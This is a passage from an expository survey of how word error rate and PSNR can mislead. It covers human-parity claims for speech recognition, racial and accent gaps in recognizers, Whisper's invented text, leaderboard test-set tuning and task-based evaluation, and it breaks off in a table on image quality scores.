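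On Switchboard, the recognizer's word error rate was 5.8% and the transcribers' was 5.9%, a difference of about 21 words in 21,400. On CallHome, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) analyzed the same transcripts in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* and found no statistically significant difference between the recognizer and the transcribers. Because the transcribers' error rate was almost twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard, Xiong and colleagues wrote that a single figure for human error is "inappropriate to cite".

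### How the claim depended on the human baseline

Researchers at IBM thought a 5.9% error rate was rather high for people, so they ran their own measurement (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017). They hired three transcribers with good records on earlier projects and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts. Each transcriber listened to the audio three or four times, and then a fourth, senior transcriber checked the work.

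| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |

IBM used the best transcriber's error rate after checking as the human standard, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By that standard, neither company had reached parity. On Switchboard, both systems' error rates were less than a percentage point above the standard and lower than one of the three transcribers' rates before checking. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". All three transcribers did clearly better than both systems there, even before checking.

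Saon and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement about CallHome to words that transcribers left out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that pressure to work fast might explain their transcribers' omissions. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers also had access to the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and habits of speech.

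Which baseline is right depends on the question. A company deciding whether to replace its transcription supplier needs to know how accurate the supplier's ordinary work is, and Microsoft measured that. Someone asking whether machines recognize speech as well as people can needs IBM's figure, or an even lower one. Stolcke and Droppo point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would make fewer errors still. (In one respect IBM's figure flatters people, since it comes from whichever transcriber happened to do best on this test.)

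At a low enough WER, the remaining "errors" are differences in judgment rather than mistakes. Very careful transcribers of similar calls disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the discrepancies between very careful transcripts are "judgment calls" over contractions, hesitations and rapid or difficult speech. A system with a WER near 4% on such calls may therefore be about as accurate as the reference transcripts can measure.

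In August 2017, Microsoft (2017) announced that an improved system had reached IBM's 5.1% on Switchboard. The announcement gave no figure for CallHome, where the 2016 system had been more than four points behind IBM's best transcriber.

### Human and machine errors on the same calls

Equal error rates can consist of very different errors. On CallHome, Microsoft's recognizer replaced words with wrong ones more often than the human transcribers did (6.5% of words versus 4.1%) but omitted words less often (3.3% versus 6.5%).

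In most other respects, Stolcke and Droppo found the errors surprisingly alike. Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe were usually hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both made most of their errors on short words such as "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the recognizer often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh", 45 times on CallHome against 5 for the transcribers. The two sounds have opposite functions, since "uh" signals that the speaker wants to go on and "uh-huh" invites the other person to. But these confusions added only about 0.2 points to the WER.

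Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a speech conference a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance and asked them to guess which was which. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is consistent with chance. They did not hear the audio, so the experiment tested only whether the errors looked different on the page.

Saon and colleagues had also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. A recognizer could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo replied that the machine's average error was higher for the four speakers absent from the training data, at 7.5% against 5.9% for the rest. But they also found that the transcribers' error rose by almost the same proportion, from 6.0% to 7.7%. The transcribers had not trained on anyone's voice, so those four people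 were probably harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out some benefit from the overlap.

So the average was a fair summary for most callers in the test. The machine's error rates varied slightly less from speaker to speaker than the transcribers' did, once Stolcke and Droppo excluded people who joined in on someone else's side of a CallHome call. The recognizer assumed one speaker per side, and its error rates for two of these people were 37.5% and 64.7%. They said too little to affect the overall error rate much.

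### What the test left out

In its 2017 announcement, Microsoft listed what remained hard: noisy places with distant microphones, accented speech, and speaking styles and languages with little training data. It added that recognizing words is different from understanding their meaning.

The speech researcher Awni Hannun, in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), used a similar list to argue against the claim. Hannun thought the progress on conversational speech was astounding but the talk of human-level performance was too broad, like judging a self-driving car after a sunny day in one town with no traffic. Switchboard's speakers are native English speakers, mostly American, recorded on separate microphones with little background noise. Switchboard does not test whether a system can follow several speakers interrupting each other in one room, as people often can.

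Hannun also objected that WER counts harmless slips and errors of meaning equally. In Hannun's experience, human transcribers make fewer and milder errors of meaning than recognizers do. Stolcke and Droppo did not measure this in their comparison.

Even the human baseline depends on who transcribes the speech. In an earlier comparison that Hannun reproduces, human transcribers did worse on non-American accents, probably because most of them were American. Hannun expects people from the speakers' own region to do much better. A machine could therefore match the human baseline and still do far worse than people from that region would.

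Customers also could not buy the system with the 5.8% error rate. It combined the outputs of many neural networks, the best of which had an error rate of 6.4% by itself. Hannun considered such combinations too slow and expensive for products.

### Five commercial recognizers and two groups of speakers

Neither Microsoft's nor IBM's report gave error rates by race or dialect. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) measured them for commercial products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

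The recordings were interviews that linguists had conducted for other purposes. The 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, from Washington, DC, and from Rochester, New York. Many of them spoke, to varying degrees, African American Vernacular English, which has its own pronunciation and grammar. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. Koenecke and colleagues cut out passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, then matched the two groups on age, gender and length of passage. That left 2,141 passages from each group, 19.8 hours in all.

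The average word error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate for both groups, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23. Every system did worse for Black speakers by a similar factor, so switching to a more accurate system would have lowered the error rate but left most of the relative gap.

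The averages also conceal how often a transcript was useless. In 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, more than half the words were wrong, against 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets. The mean error rate was less than twice as high for Black speakers, but failures this severe were about 14 times as common. A mean of 0.35 could instead have come from snippets that all had about a third of their words wrong, which a reader might still follow. (These shares use each snippet's average over the five systems, so they leave out snippets on which one system failed badly and the others coped.)

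The gap and the severe failures barely affect the overall score if a test set contains few Black speakers. The table applies the weighted sum to Koenecke and colleagues' figures.

| Share of snippets from Black speakers | Average WER | Snippets with more than half the words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 27.0% | 12.3% |

When one group makes up 5% of the snippets, the average error rate is 19.8%, less than a point above the rate for white speakers alone. A reader who saw only that average could not tell that the group's error rate was 35%, or that its snippets accounted for over 40% of the worst failures.

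The average error rate for Black speakers hides considerable differences between places. The median error rate was 0.38 in Princeville and 0.31 in Washington but only 0.20 in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 0.18. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 snippets and found them most often in Princeville and least often in Rochester. Error rates rose with the density of these features, so dialect probably explains much of the variation among Black speakers.

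### Testing identical phrases

Recognizers of this kind usually had two main parts, either of which could have caused the gap. An acoustic model identified the speech sounds in the audio, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow each other.

Koenecke and colleagues found little sign that vocabulary or grammar caused the gap between the two groups. At least 98% of the words that each group spoke were in the systems' vocabularies. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers tested three public ones. These predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average, partly because those speakers used fewer different words. The public models did give some dialect grammar a low probability, and rated "he a pastor" much less likely than "he's a pastor", but such constructions were too rare to make the Black speakers' snippets harder to predict overall.

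To test the acoustic models, the researchers found 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the". The average WER was still about 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. Google's system had the smallest gap, at 0.17 against 0.11. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems were failing on pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, probably because the acoustic models had too little training audio from Black speakers.

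Even when the words were identical, the recordings differed, because the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape and the others were digital. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested how much this mattered with Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI trained on audio from the web. Its WER was 56% on the Princeville tapes but 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town in a professionally recorded documentary. Poor sound may therefore explain a large part of Princeville's result, but it can't explain Washington's, since Koenecke and colleagues used digital recordings from there and the median error was still well above that of either California site.

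Li and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Whisper further on the interview collection. Its average WER fell from about 34% to 27% on held-out interviews but rose from 29% to 82% on the documentary. A developer who checked only the held-out interviews would have counted this as an improvement.

Koenecke and colleagues had acknowledged that their two groups of speakers came from opposite sides of the country. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers who all came from Washington State and read the same word list under similar recording conditions. Four commercial systems, tested in 2022, had an average WER of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's system had 21% for both. A difference in region can't explain the average gap, but its exact size means little because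 each group had only four speakers.

*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) addresses sound quality with Fair-Speech, a Meta collection of US speakers reading the same prompts. After a statistical adjustment for each recording's estimated signal-to-noise ratio, error rates still differed between ethnic groups in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. The adjustment increased the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates by 15% on average. Background noise therefore did not produce the gap, although the adjustment does not cover echo or distortion.

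### Gaps in recent systems

Error rates have fallen a long way since 2020 for every group, but gaps remain in most systems. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine freely available recognizers on Fair-Speech. All nine had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on a standard test of clearly read audiobooks. On Fair-Speech, all nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. The table shows four of the nine.

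| System | All speakers | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6% | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 7.6% | 12.1% |

Choosing the system with the best average works here, because Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate in all seven groups. Its error rate for Black speakers is three times its rate for white speakers. That ratio is larger than the one Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020, because the rate for white speakers is so low. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the ratio and the error rate for each group, since a system can also have a small ratio when its error rates are high for everyone.

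Canary-Qwen ranks second, with a lower average error rate than Whisper-large-v3, but it makes more errors for Black speakers, so a company with mostly Black customers would do better with Whisper. The gap between Black and white speakers also shrank between Whisper's small version and large-v3. Error fell from 18.6% to 10.2% for Black speakers and from 10.5% to 9.4% for white speakers, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

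Such progress may not be typical, at least for accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that include speakers with many accents. In each set they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and its decline with newer systems was statistically significant in only two sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look larger than a typical speaker would experience, and 16 systems are too few to detect a slow improvement. Still, the results show that newer systems are not reliably better for these speakers.

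MMS, a Meta system built for more than a thousand languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on short English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. The increase for mainstream US English was far smaller. MMS's developers had tested it on Common Voice, a large multilingual collection, and averaged the results over all of it. Metzger and colleagues argue that less common English accents make up so little of that collection that failures on them would barely change the average.

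A gap in transcription accuracy between groups of speakers can also distort measurements made from the transcripts. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, studied software that gives mathematics tutors feedback on how they talk to students. The software transcribes lessons with Whisper, then counts useful techniques such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Black tutors used better teaching talk than white tutors in human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared in Whisper's. Whisper was less accurate for the Black tutors, so the software misclassified more of what they said. Further training on Black speakers' recordings reduced the problem but did not remove it.

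## Recognizers trained on web-scale audio: low average error, new kinds of failure

A discrepancy in error rates motivated the development of Whisper, the recognizer in several of the studies above. By 2022 the best systems had a word error rate of 1.4% on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read audiobooks that is central to speech research, compared with 5.8% for people. Yet recognizers trained on LibriSpeech made far more errors than people did on other recordings.

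Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) offered an explanation in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. LibriSpeech measures different abilities in people and in recognizers. People who transcribe it have usually had no practice on it, so their score shows how well they handle unfamiliar material. The recognizers had already trained on a great deal of speech from the same collection, so they were being tested on familiar material.

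Whisper's developers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts found on the internet. They tested it on existing speech datasets without training it on any of them, and compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0, the LibriSpeech-trained system whose score on clean LibriSpeech was closest to Whisper's.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
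| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Newspaper sentences | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Average of 13 collections, without clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Two systems with the same score on the standard test differed by more than a factor of two elsewhere. The name for this kind of difference is effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is how much better a system does on shifted data than its score on the standard test would predict:

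effective robustness = error expected from the standard score − error measured on the new data

If we take wav2vec 2.0's error as the expected error for a system that scores 2.7% on LibriSpeech, Whisper's effective robustness is 29.3 − 12.8 = 16.5 percentage points. One matched system gives only a rough expectation, but Whisper also beat all the other LibriSpeech-trained models in the comparison by a wide margin. Effective robustness differs from average accuracy across many collections, which a developer can raise by making a system better at everything, including LibriSpeech.

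The smallest version of Whisper had an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, about two and a half times that of wav2vec 2.0. Anyone choosing by LibriSpeech score would have ruled it out, even though it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other collections.

Broad training did reduce accuracy on narrow tests. Whisper's 13.8% error rate on Switchboard is more than double the 5.8% of the system Microsoft built for such calls in 2016, though the two teams cleaned up transcripts by different rules. Many of the 14 comparison models still did better than Whisper when Radford and colleagues added a little noise to LibriSpeech recordings, but all 14 did worse than Whisper in pub noise at a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB. Training on noisy digits had produced a similar crossover on Aurora-2.

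On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, professional transcribers were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A service that combined people with software was 1.15 points more accurate than Whisper.

### Invented sentences

Whisper generates a transcript one small piece of text at a time, predicting each piece from both the audio and the text so far. It therefore works partly as a language model and can continue a sentence with words that nobody spoke. Radford and colleagues saw a mild form of this during development, when Whisper often added plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong. Many web transcripts name the speaker, and the model had learned to do the same even when nothing in the recording identified who was speaking. Some extra training on transcripts without names stopped this.

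In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues looked for longer passages of invented text. They used recorded interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran each segment through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the actual speech. They confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total, contained invented text. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

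The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate. One speaker told a story in which someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The 187 segments yielded 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of those harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained invented violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained a false name, relationship or health condition, and 8% imitated an authoritative source, for example by thanking viewers as a video presenter would or by linking to a website.

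Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. The gap was slightly wider when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits. Pauses probably explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. In both groups, segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain invented text.

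OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, which reduced the problem but did not end it. In December, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. In a random sample of 250 segments, the transcript of one contained invented text that had not appeared in either earlier run.

### Why word error rate barely registers them

Each invented word counts as an insertion, so inventions do raise WER. The rise is

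rise in WER = share of segments with an invention × invented words per invention / average words per segment

The segments in *Careless Whisper* averaged about 14 words. If 1.4% of them gain an invented sentence of 14 words, WER rises by 0.014 × 14 / 14, or 1.4 points. The harmful inventions account for about half a point of that. Mansoor and colleagues found that rescoring their dictation results with Whisper's rules for numbers and fillers lowered every system's WER on quiet English by 1.0 to 3.8 points. A formatting choice can therefore change WER more than all the invented sentences combined.

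Invented text is also harder to spot than misheard words. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", as Koenecke and colleagues point out, but has no way to tell that a fluent extra sentence is false.

WER is undefined for a clip with no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Researchers instead measure how often a recognizer outputs any text for such clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues got a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on a different set of clips. Such rates evidently depend on the test set at least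 as much as WER does.

Aparin and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal signals and reduced the rate to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss. These repairs barely show up in WER, so a developer who tracked only WER would have had little reason to attempt them.

In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), recognizers from developers other than OpenAI, some of them after further training, wrote text for 25% to 36% of files containing only noise. Koenecke and colleagues had believed in 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable invented text. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show how often the other services invent text on other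 audio.

### Listeners and recognizers in noise

Lippmann's 1997 comparison found that people were far better than machines at recognizing speech in noise. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, made the comparison again, testing native British listeners against Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. ScienceBlog's *AI Outperforms Humans in Understanding Speech* reports that the newest Whisper did better than the listeners in most conditions, but not in the noise of a crowded pub. Two years earlier, Whisper had stood out among recognizers in pub noise.

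Listeners and recognizers made different kinds of errors. The University of Zurich's account of the study describes listeners who wrote fragments of a sentence and left out the rest. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper usually produced a full grammatical sentence, but was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information.

Omitting three words, as the listener does, adds the same amount to WER as replacing them with three plausible wrong ones, as the recognizer does. But the recognizer's errors are harder to notice because they leave no obvious gap in the transcript.

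*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) found a similar result for people speaking a second language. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavier noise. The researchers had hoped to use recognizers in place of listeners to measure how intelligible a speaker is. Equal accuracy is not quite enough for that if recognizers and listeners make different errors.

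Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, measured a recognizer's tendency to substitute wrong words while building a memory assistant that stores what people say. When they added noise to LibriSpeech recordings, the recognizer's WER rose from 5.7% to 10.6% at 5 dB, but it never left out more than 0.3% of the words. Almost all the extra errors were wrong words, which the assistant would later retrieve as if someone had said them.

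### Public rankings and private recordings

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, is the most widely used public ranking of recognizers. It removes formatting differences, computes WER on each of several collections and ranks systems by the average, weighting every collection equally regardless of size. Many of the recordings, including LibriSpeech, are public, so developers can tune their systems to them.

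In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from the leaderboard for signs of such tuning. In one test, they silenced a name or number in a recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. In another, they used recordings of parliamentary speeches whose official transcripts contain mistakes. Some models reproduced the mistakes but transcribed the same sentences correctly when a generic synthetic voice spoke them. Most of the 11 models, including several near the top of the rankings, showed signs of tuning in at least one of four tests. These results are preliminary and come mainly from one collection. Hugging Face has added hidden test sets to the leaderboard, which makes such tuning harder.

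Recognizers with nearly equal leaderboard scores can also perform very differently on new material. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, tested three recognizers with error rates between 3.8% and 4.0% on the harder part of LibriSpeech. On recordings of an Australian researcher summarizing technical papers, the error rates were 18.2% for Whisper, 8.6% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 5.1% for CrisperWhisper. The recordings cover only one speaker, and the reference transcripts were made by correcting CrisperWhisper's output by hand, which probably lowers its measured error rate. When the researchers played the recordings at one and a half times the speed, CrisperWhisper's error rate rose to 25.6%, about the same as Whisper's.

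Ayllon and colleagues, of the voice AI company Hume AI, also built a test from about 17 hours of English recordings that they keep private. It covers accents, emotional speech, background sound and conversation. They ran 40 recognizers on it and averaged the four WERs, as the leaderboard does. The table gives the range for the ten systems with the best averages.

| Kind of speech | WER of the ten best systems |
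|---|---|
| With background music | 2.6–4.0% |
| Native English accents | 4.4–7.0% |
| Conversation between two people | 6.5–8.8% |
| English from countries such as India and Nigeria | 6.6–13.0% |
| Sad, bored or anxious | 7.7–11.8% |
| With background noise | 12.5–19.5% |

In background noise, even the best of these systems got about one word in eight wrong. Noise and music are both in the "background sound" category, but across all the systems the error rate was typically four to five times higher with noise. CrisperWhisper was an extreme case, with error rates of 7.3% on music and 57.2% on noise, so an average of the two would misrepresent its performance on both. Some of the noise was other people's chatter, which a recognizer can't easily filter out because it is speech too. The result is based on only 315 short clips, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

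The system with the lowest average error, ElevenLabs Scribe at 6.7%, was a good one. It also ranked first on accents, emotional speech and background sound, and third on conversation, less than a percentage point behind the leader, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. A buyer who knew nothing about future users could reasonably follow the ranking, as long as they didn't take 6.7% as a prediction of the error rate in a noisy café.

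### Missing words in dictation

Mansoor and colleagues developed a taxonomy that sorts dictation errors by where they appear, because a word error rate of 9% can hide a whole missing sentence. A word may be wrong, missing, invented, or correct but in the wrong format. A system may drop or translate one language of a bilingual message. The app may discard audio before it reaches the recognizer.

The 9% case was an illustration, but the researchers measured similar ones. On whispered English, AssemblyAI's newer system and Zoom's system had comparable error rates, at 30.5% and 34.7%. AssemblyAI's cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 messages, while Zoom's never did. Someone dictating an email could easily send it without noticing the missing words.

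All those messages came from one reader, so the team checked the finding on recordings of 107 people, who each read the same passage once normally and once in a whisper. Every system they tested had a WER between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech, but on whispers the WER was 2.1% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, 25.0% for Zoom's system and 32.0% for Qwen3-ASR. Nearly all of the errors Zoom's system and Qwen3-ASR made on whispers were missing words.

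Qwen3-ASR's losses came mostly from a separate program that, in the team's installation, decided which parts of the audio contained speech and classified much of the whispering as silence. A more lenient setting reduced the share of whispered words missing from the transcripts of the original 16 messages from 32% to 6%. Using a similar program to discard apparent silence before the audio reached Whisper raised Whisper's WER on those messages from 10.1% to 51.4%. Discarding silence is an obvious way to prevent invented text during pauses, but it can also leave whispered sentences out of the transcript.

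A weakness that affects only a small share of words barely changes the average score. Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed 81% of names correctly, compared with 91% of other words. Names made up less than 2% of the words in the test, so this weakness added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

### Word error rate and completed tasks

A voice assistant should be judged by whether it does what the user asked. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested this at the British bank NatWest. Ninety people with Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British accents recorded questions about their spending. A recognizer transcribed each question, and a language model turned the transcript into a structured request with five fields, such as the time period and the shop. A request counted as correct only if all five fields were right.

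WER averaged 6.0% across the recognizers on the clean recordings. Degrading the same recordings raised it to 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with background noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with other people talking at the same time. It reached 28.6% in the harshest condition, which simulated poor devices and audio compression and also made the speaker quieter.

WER was nevertheless a good guide to which recognizer to choose. Across 11 combinations of model and settings, its correlation with the share of correct requests was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The table shows results for six of these combinations, averaged over all the sound conditions.

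| System | Average WER | Correct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whole recordings | 11.1% | 73.7% |
| Cohere | 15.3% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron, further trained, longer look-ahead | 16.1% | 67.9% |
| Nemotron, further trained, shorter look-ahead | 17.6% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron, original, longer look-ahead | 18.2% | 66.5% |
| Nemotron, original, shorter look-ahead | 20.0% | 64.6% |

Between the best and worst of these systems, each extra point of WER corresponded to roughly one more failed request in a hundred. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B also had the lowest WER in all four accent groups, so the average did not hide a group for which another system would have been better. This evidence is limited, since there are only 11 systems and several are variants of one model.

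The correlation was much weaker for Scottish speakers, at −0.29, largely because of one system. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B received the audio in one-second pieces, as a live assistant would, it still had the second-lowest average WER, at 15.2%, but its WER for Scottish speakers was 22.2%, the highest of the 11 systems.

A correlation across systems is also weak evidence of how often any of them fails. On clean recordings, 21.9% of the requests were wrong even though about 94% of the words were right. The language model may have caused some of these failures. But recognizers often garbled shop names, dates and amounts, which carry most of the meaning in these requests. They transcribed the name of one common British retailer correctly in only 56% of cases. They sometimes turned "60 days" into "sixteen" or "six", so the customer would have received a confident answer about the wrong period.

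WER can also make a system look worse than it is. When another voice talked over the customer, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, processing the audio in one-second pieces, had a WER of 49.8%, the highest in the study, yet 67% of its requests were still correct. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and its transcripts kept the important words more often than some transcripts with lower error rates.

Jawaid and colleagues obtained an even more misleading figure, a WER of 77.4% on recordings that mix Hindi and English. The correct transcripts used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, but their recognizer wrote in Latin letters, so a correctly recognized Hindi word still counted as an error. They report the figure only as an upper limit, and nobody has established the true rate.

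A transcript in the wrong script can be harmless or useless, depending on who reads it. In the dictation study, Qwen3-ASR transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari instead of the Urdu script, although the researchers had selected Urdu. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are close, so many of the words may have been right, but a user who can't read Devanagari couldn't use the text.

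## Images with the same PSNR that look different

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the usual score for compressed and restored images. Like word error rate, it doesn't reflect how much an error matters to people. A slightly brightened copy of a photograph and a badly blurred one can get the same score. Engineers have known this for decades but still report PSNR, partly for good reasons.

### Why engineers chose squared error

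PSNR is mean squared error (MSE) on a decibel scale, so for images with the same peak value the two measures always give the same ranking. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list the advantages of MSE before they criticize it. It has no parameters to set, and computing it takes only one multiplication and two additions per pixel.

MSE also suits noise that adds to the signal. If a camera sensor adds random noise with an MSE of 20 and a transmission link adds unrelated noise with an MSE of 30, the total is 50, so engineers can work on each source separately. The total stays the same when a program converts the image into frequencies with a Fourier transform or a similar method. An engineer whose compression program rounds the frequency values can therefore work out the pixel error without converting the image back.

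Engineers probably like mean squared error (MSE) mainly because it is easy to minimize. It changes smoothly and often has a single lowest point, so they can sometimes find the best filter with algebra alone. The Wiener filter, the classic method for removing blur and noise, is the linear filter with the lowest expected squared error. Compression researchers looked for the lowest MSE they could reach with a given number of bits.

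Seshadrinathan, Pappas and colleagues write in *Image Quality Assessment* (2009) that MSE and PSNR were perhaps the earliest image quality metrics. Both stayed in use because anyone with a new method needed an MSE or PSNR figure to compare it with the old ones. Wang and Bovik describe attitudes ranging from "it's easy to use and not so bad" to "everyone else uses it".

These advantages are unrelated to what people see. Gauss, who introduced MSE in statistics, noted that it was a convenient but arbitrary measure of actual loss.

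### An average over pixels, then over images

Suppose a program changes every pixel of an 8-bit image by 10 levels out of 255. The MSE is 10² = 100. Another program leaves 99% of the pixels exactly right and gets 1% wrong by 100 levels, so its MSE is 0.01 × 100² = 100. Both images have

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / 100) ≈ 28.1 dB

If all the changes in the first image are upwards, the picture is slightly brighter and few people would mind. In the second, the wrong pixels might be scattered specks. But in an image of 512 × 512 pixels, 1% is also enough to fill a square 51 pixels wide, which could cover a face. (Squaring does at least penalize large errors. The average absolute error is 10 levels in the first image and only 1 in the second.)

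Researchers then average over images, and the result depends on whether they average the PSNR values or the mean squared errors (MSEs). An image at 40 dB has an MSE of 6.5, and one at 20 dB has an MSE of 650. Averaging the two PSNR values gives 30 dB, while averaging the two MSEs gives 328, which corresponds to 23 dB.

Averaging decibels lets an excellent result offset a bad one. A developer who improves the good image from 40 to 50 dB raises the mean PSNR by 5 dB, exactly as much as by improving the bad one from 20 to 30 dB. With pooled errors, the first improvement adds only 0.04 dB and the second adds 9.6 dB. The choice can also reverse a ranking, as in this hypothetical comparison:

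| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Mean of the decibels | PSNR of the pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 40 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | 23 dB |
| Program B | 29 dB | 29 dB | 29 dB | 29 dB |

Researchers calculate the PSNR of a video in different ways. *AudioLift* (2026), about making a moving 3D head from one photograph and a soundtrack, averages the decibel values of each frame. *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) pools the squared errors of the whole clip before taking the logarithm. *Explore Cross-Codec Quality-Rate Convex Hulls Relation for Adaptive Streaming* (2024) averages decibel values over both frames and colour channels, giving the brightness channel four times the weight of each of the other two. PSNRs from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same video.

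### Equal error in a photograph of Einstein

Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in various ways. The table gives nine of the results. The last column gives SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

| Change to the photograph | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shift in brightness | 309 | 23.2 dB | 0.987 |
| Stretched contrast | 306 | 23.3 dB | 0.928 |
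| Scattered specks | 313 | 23.2 dB | 0.730 |
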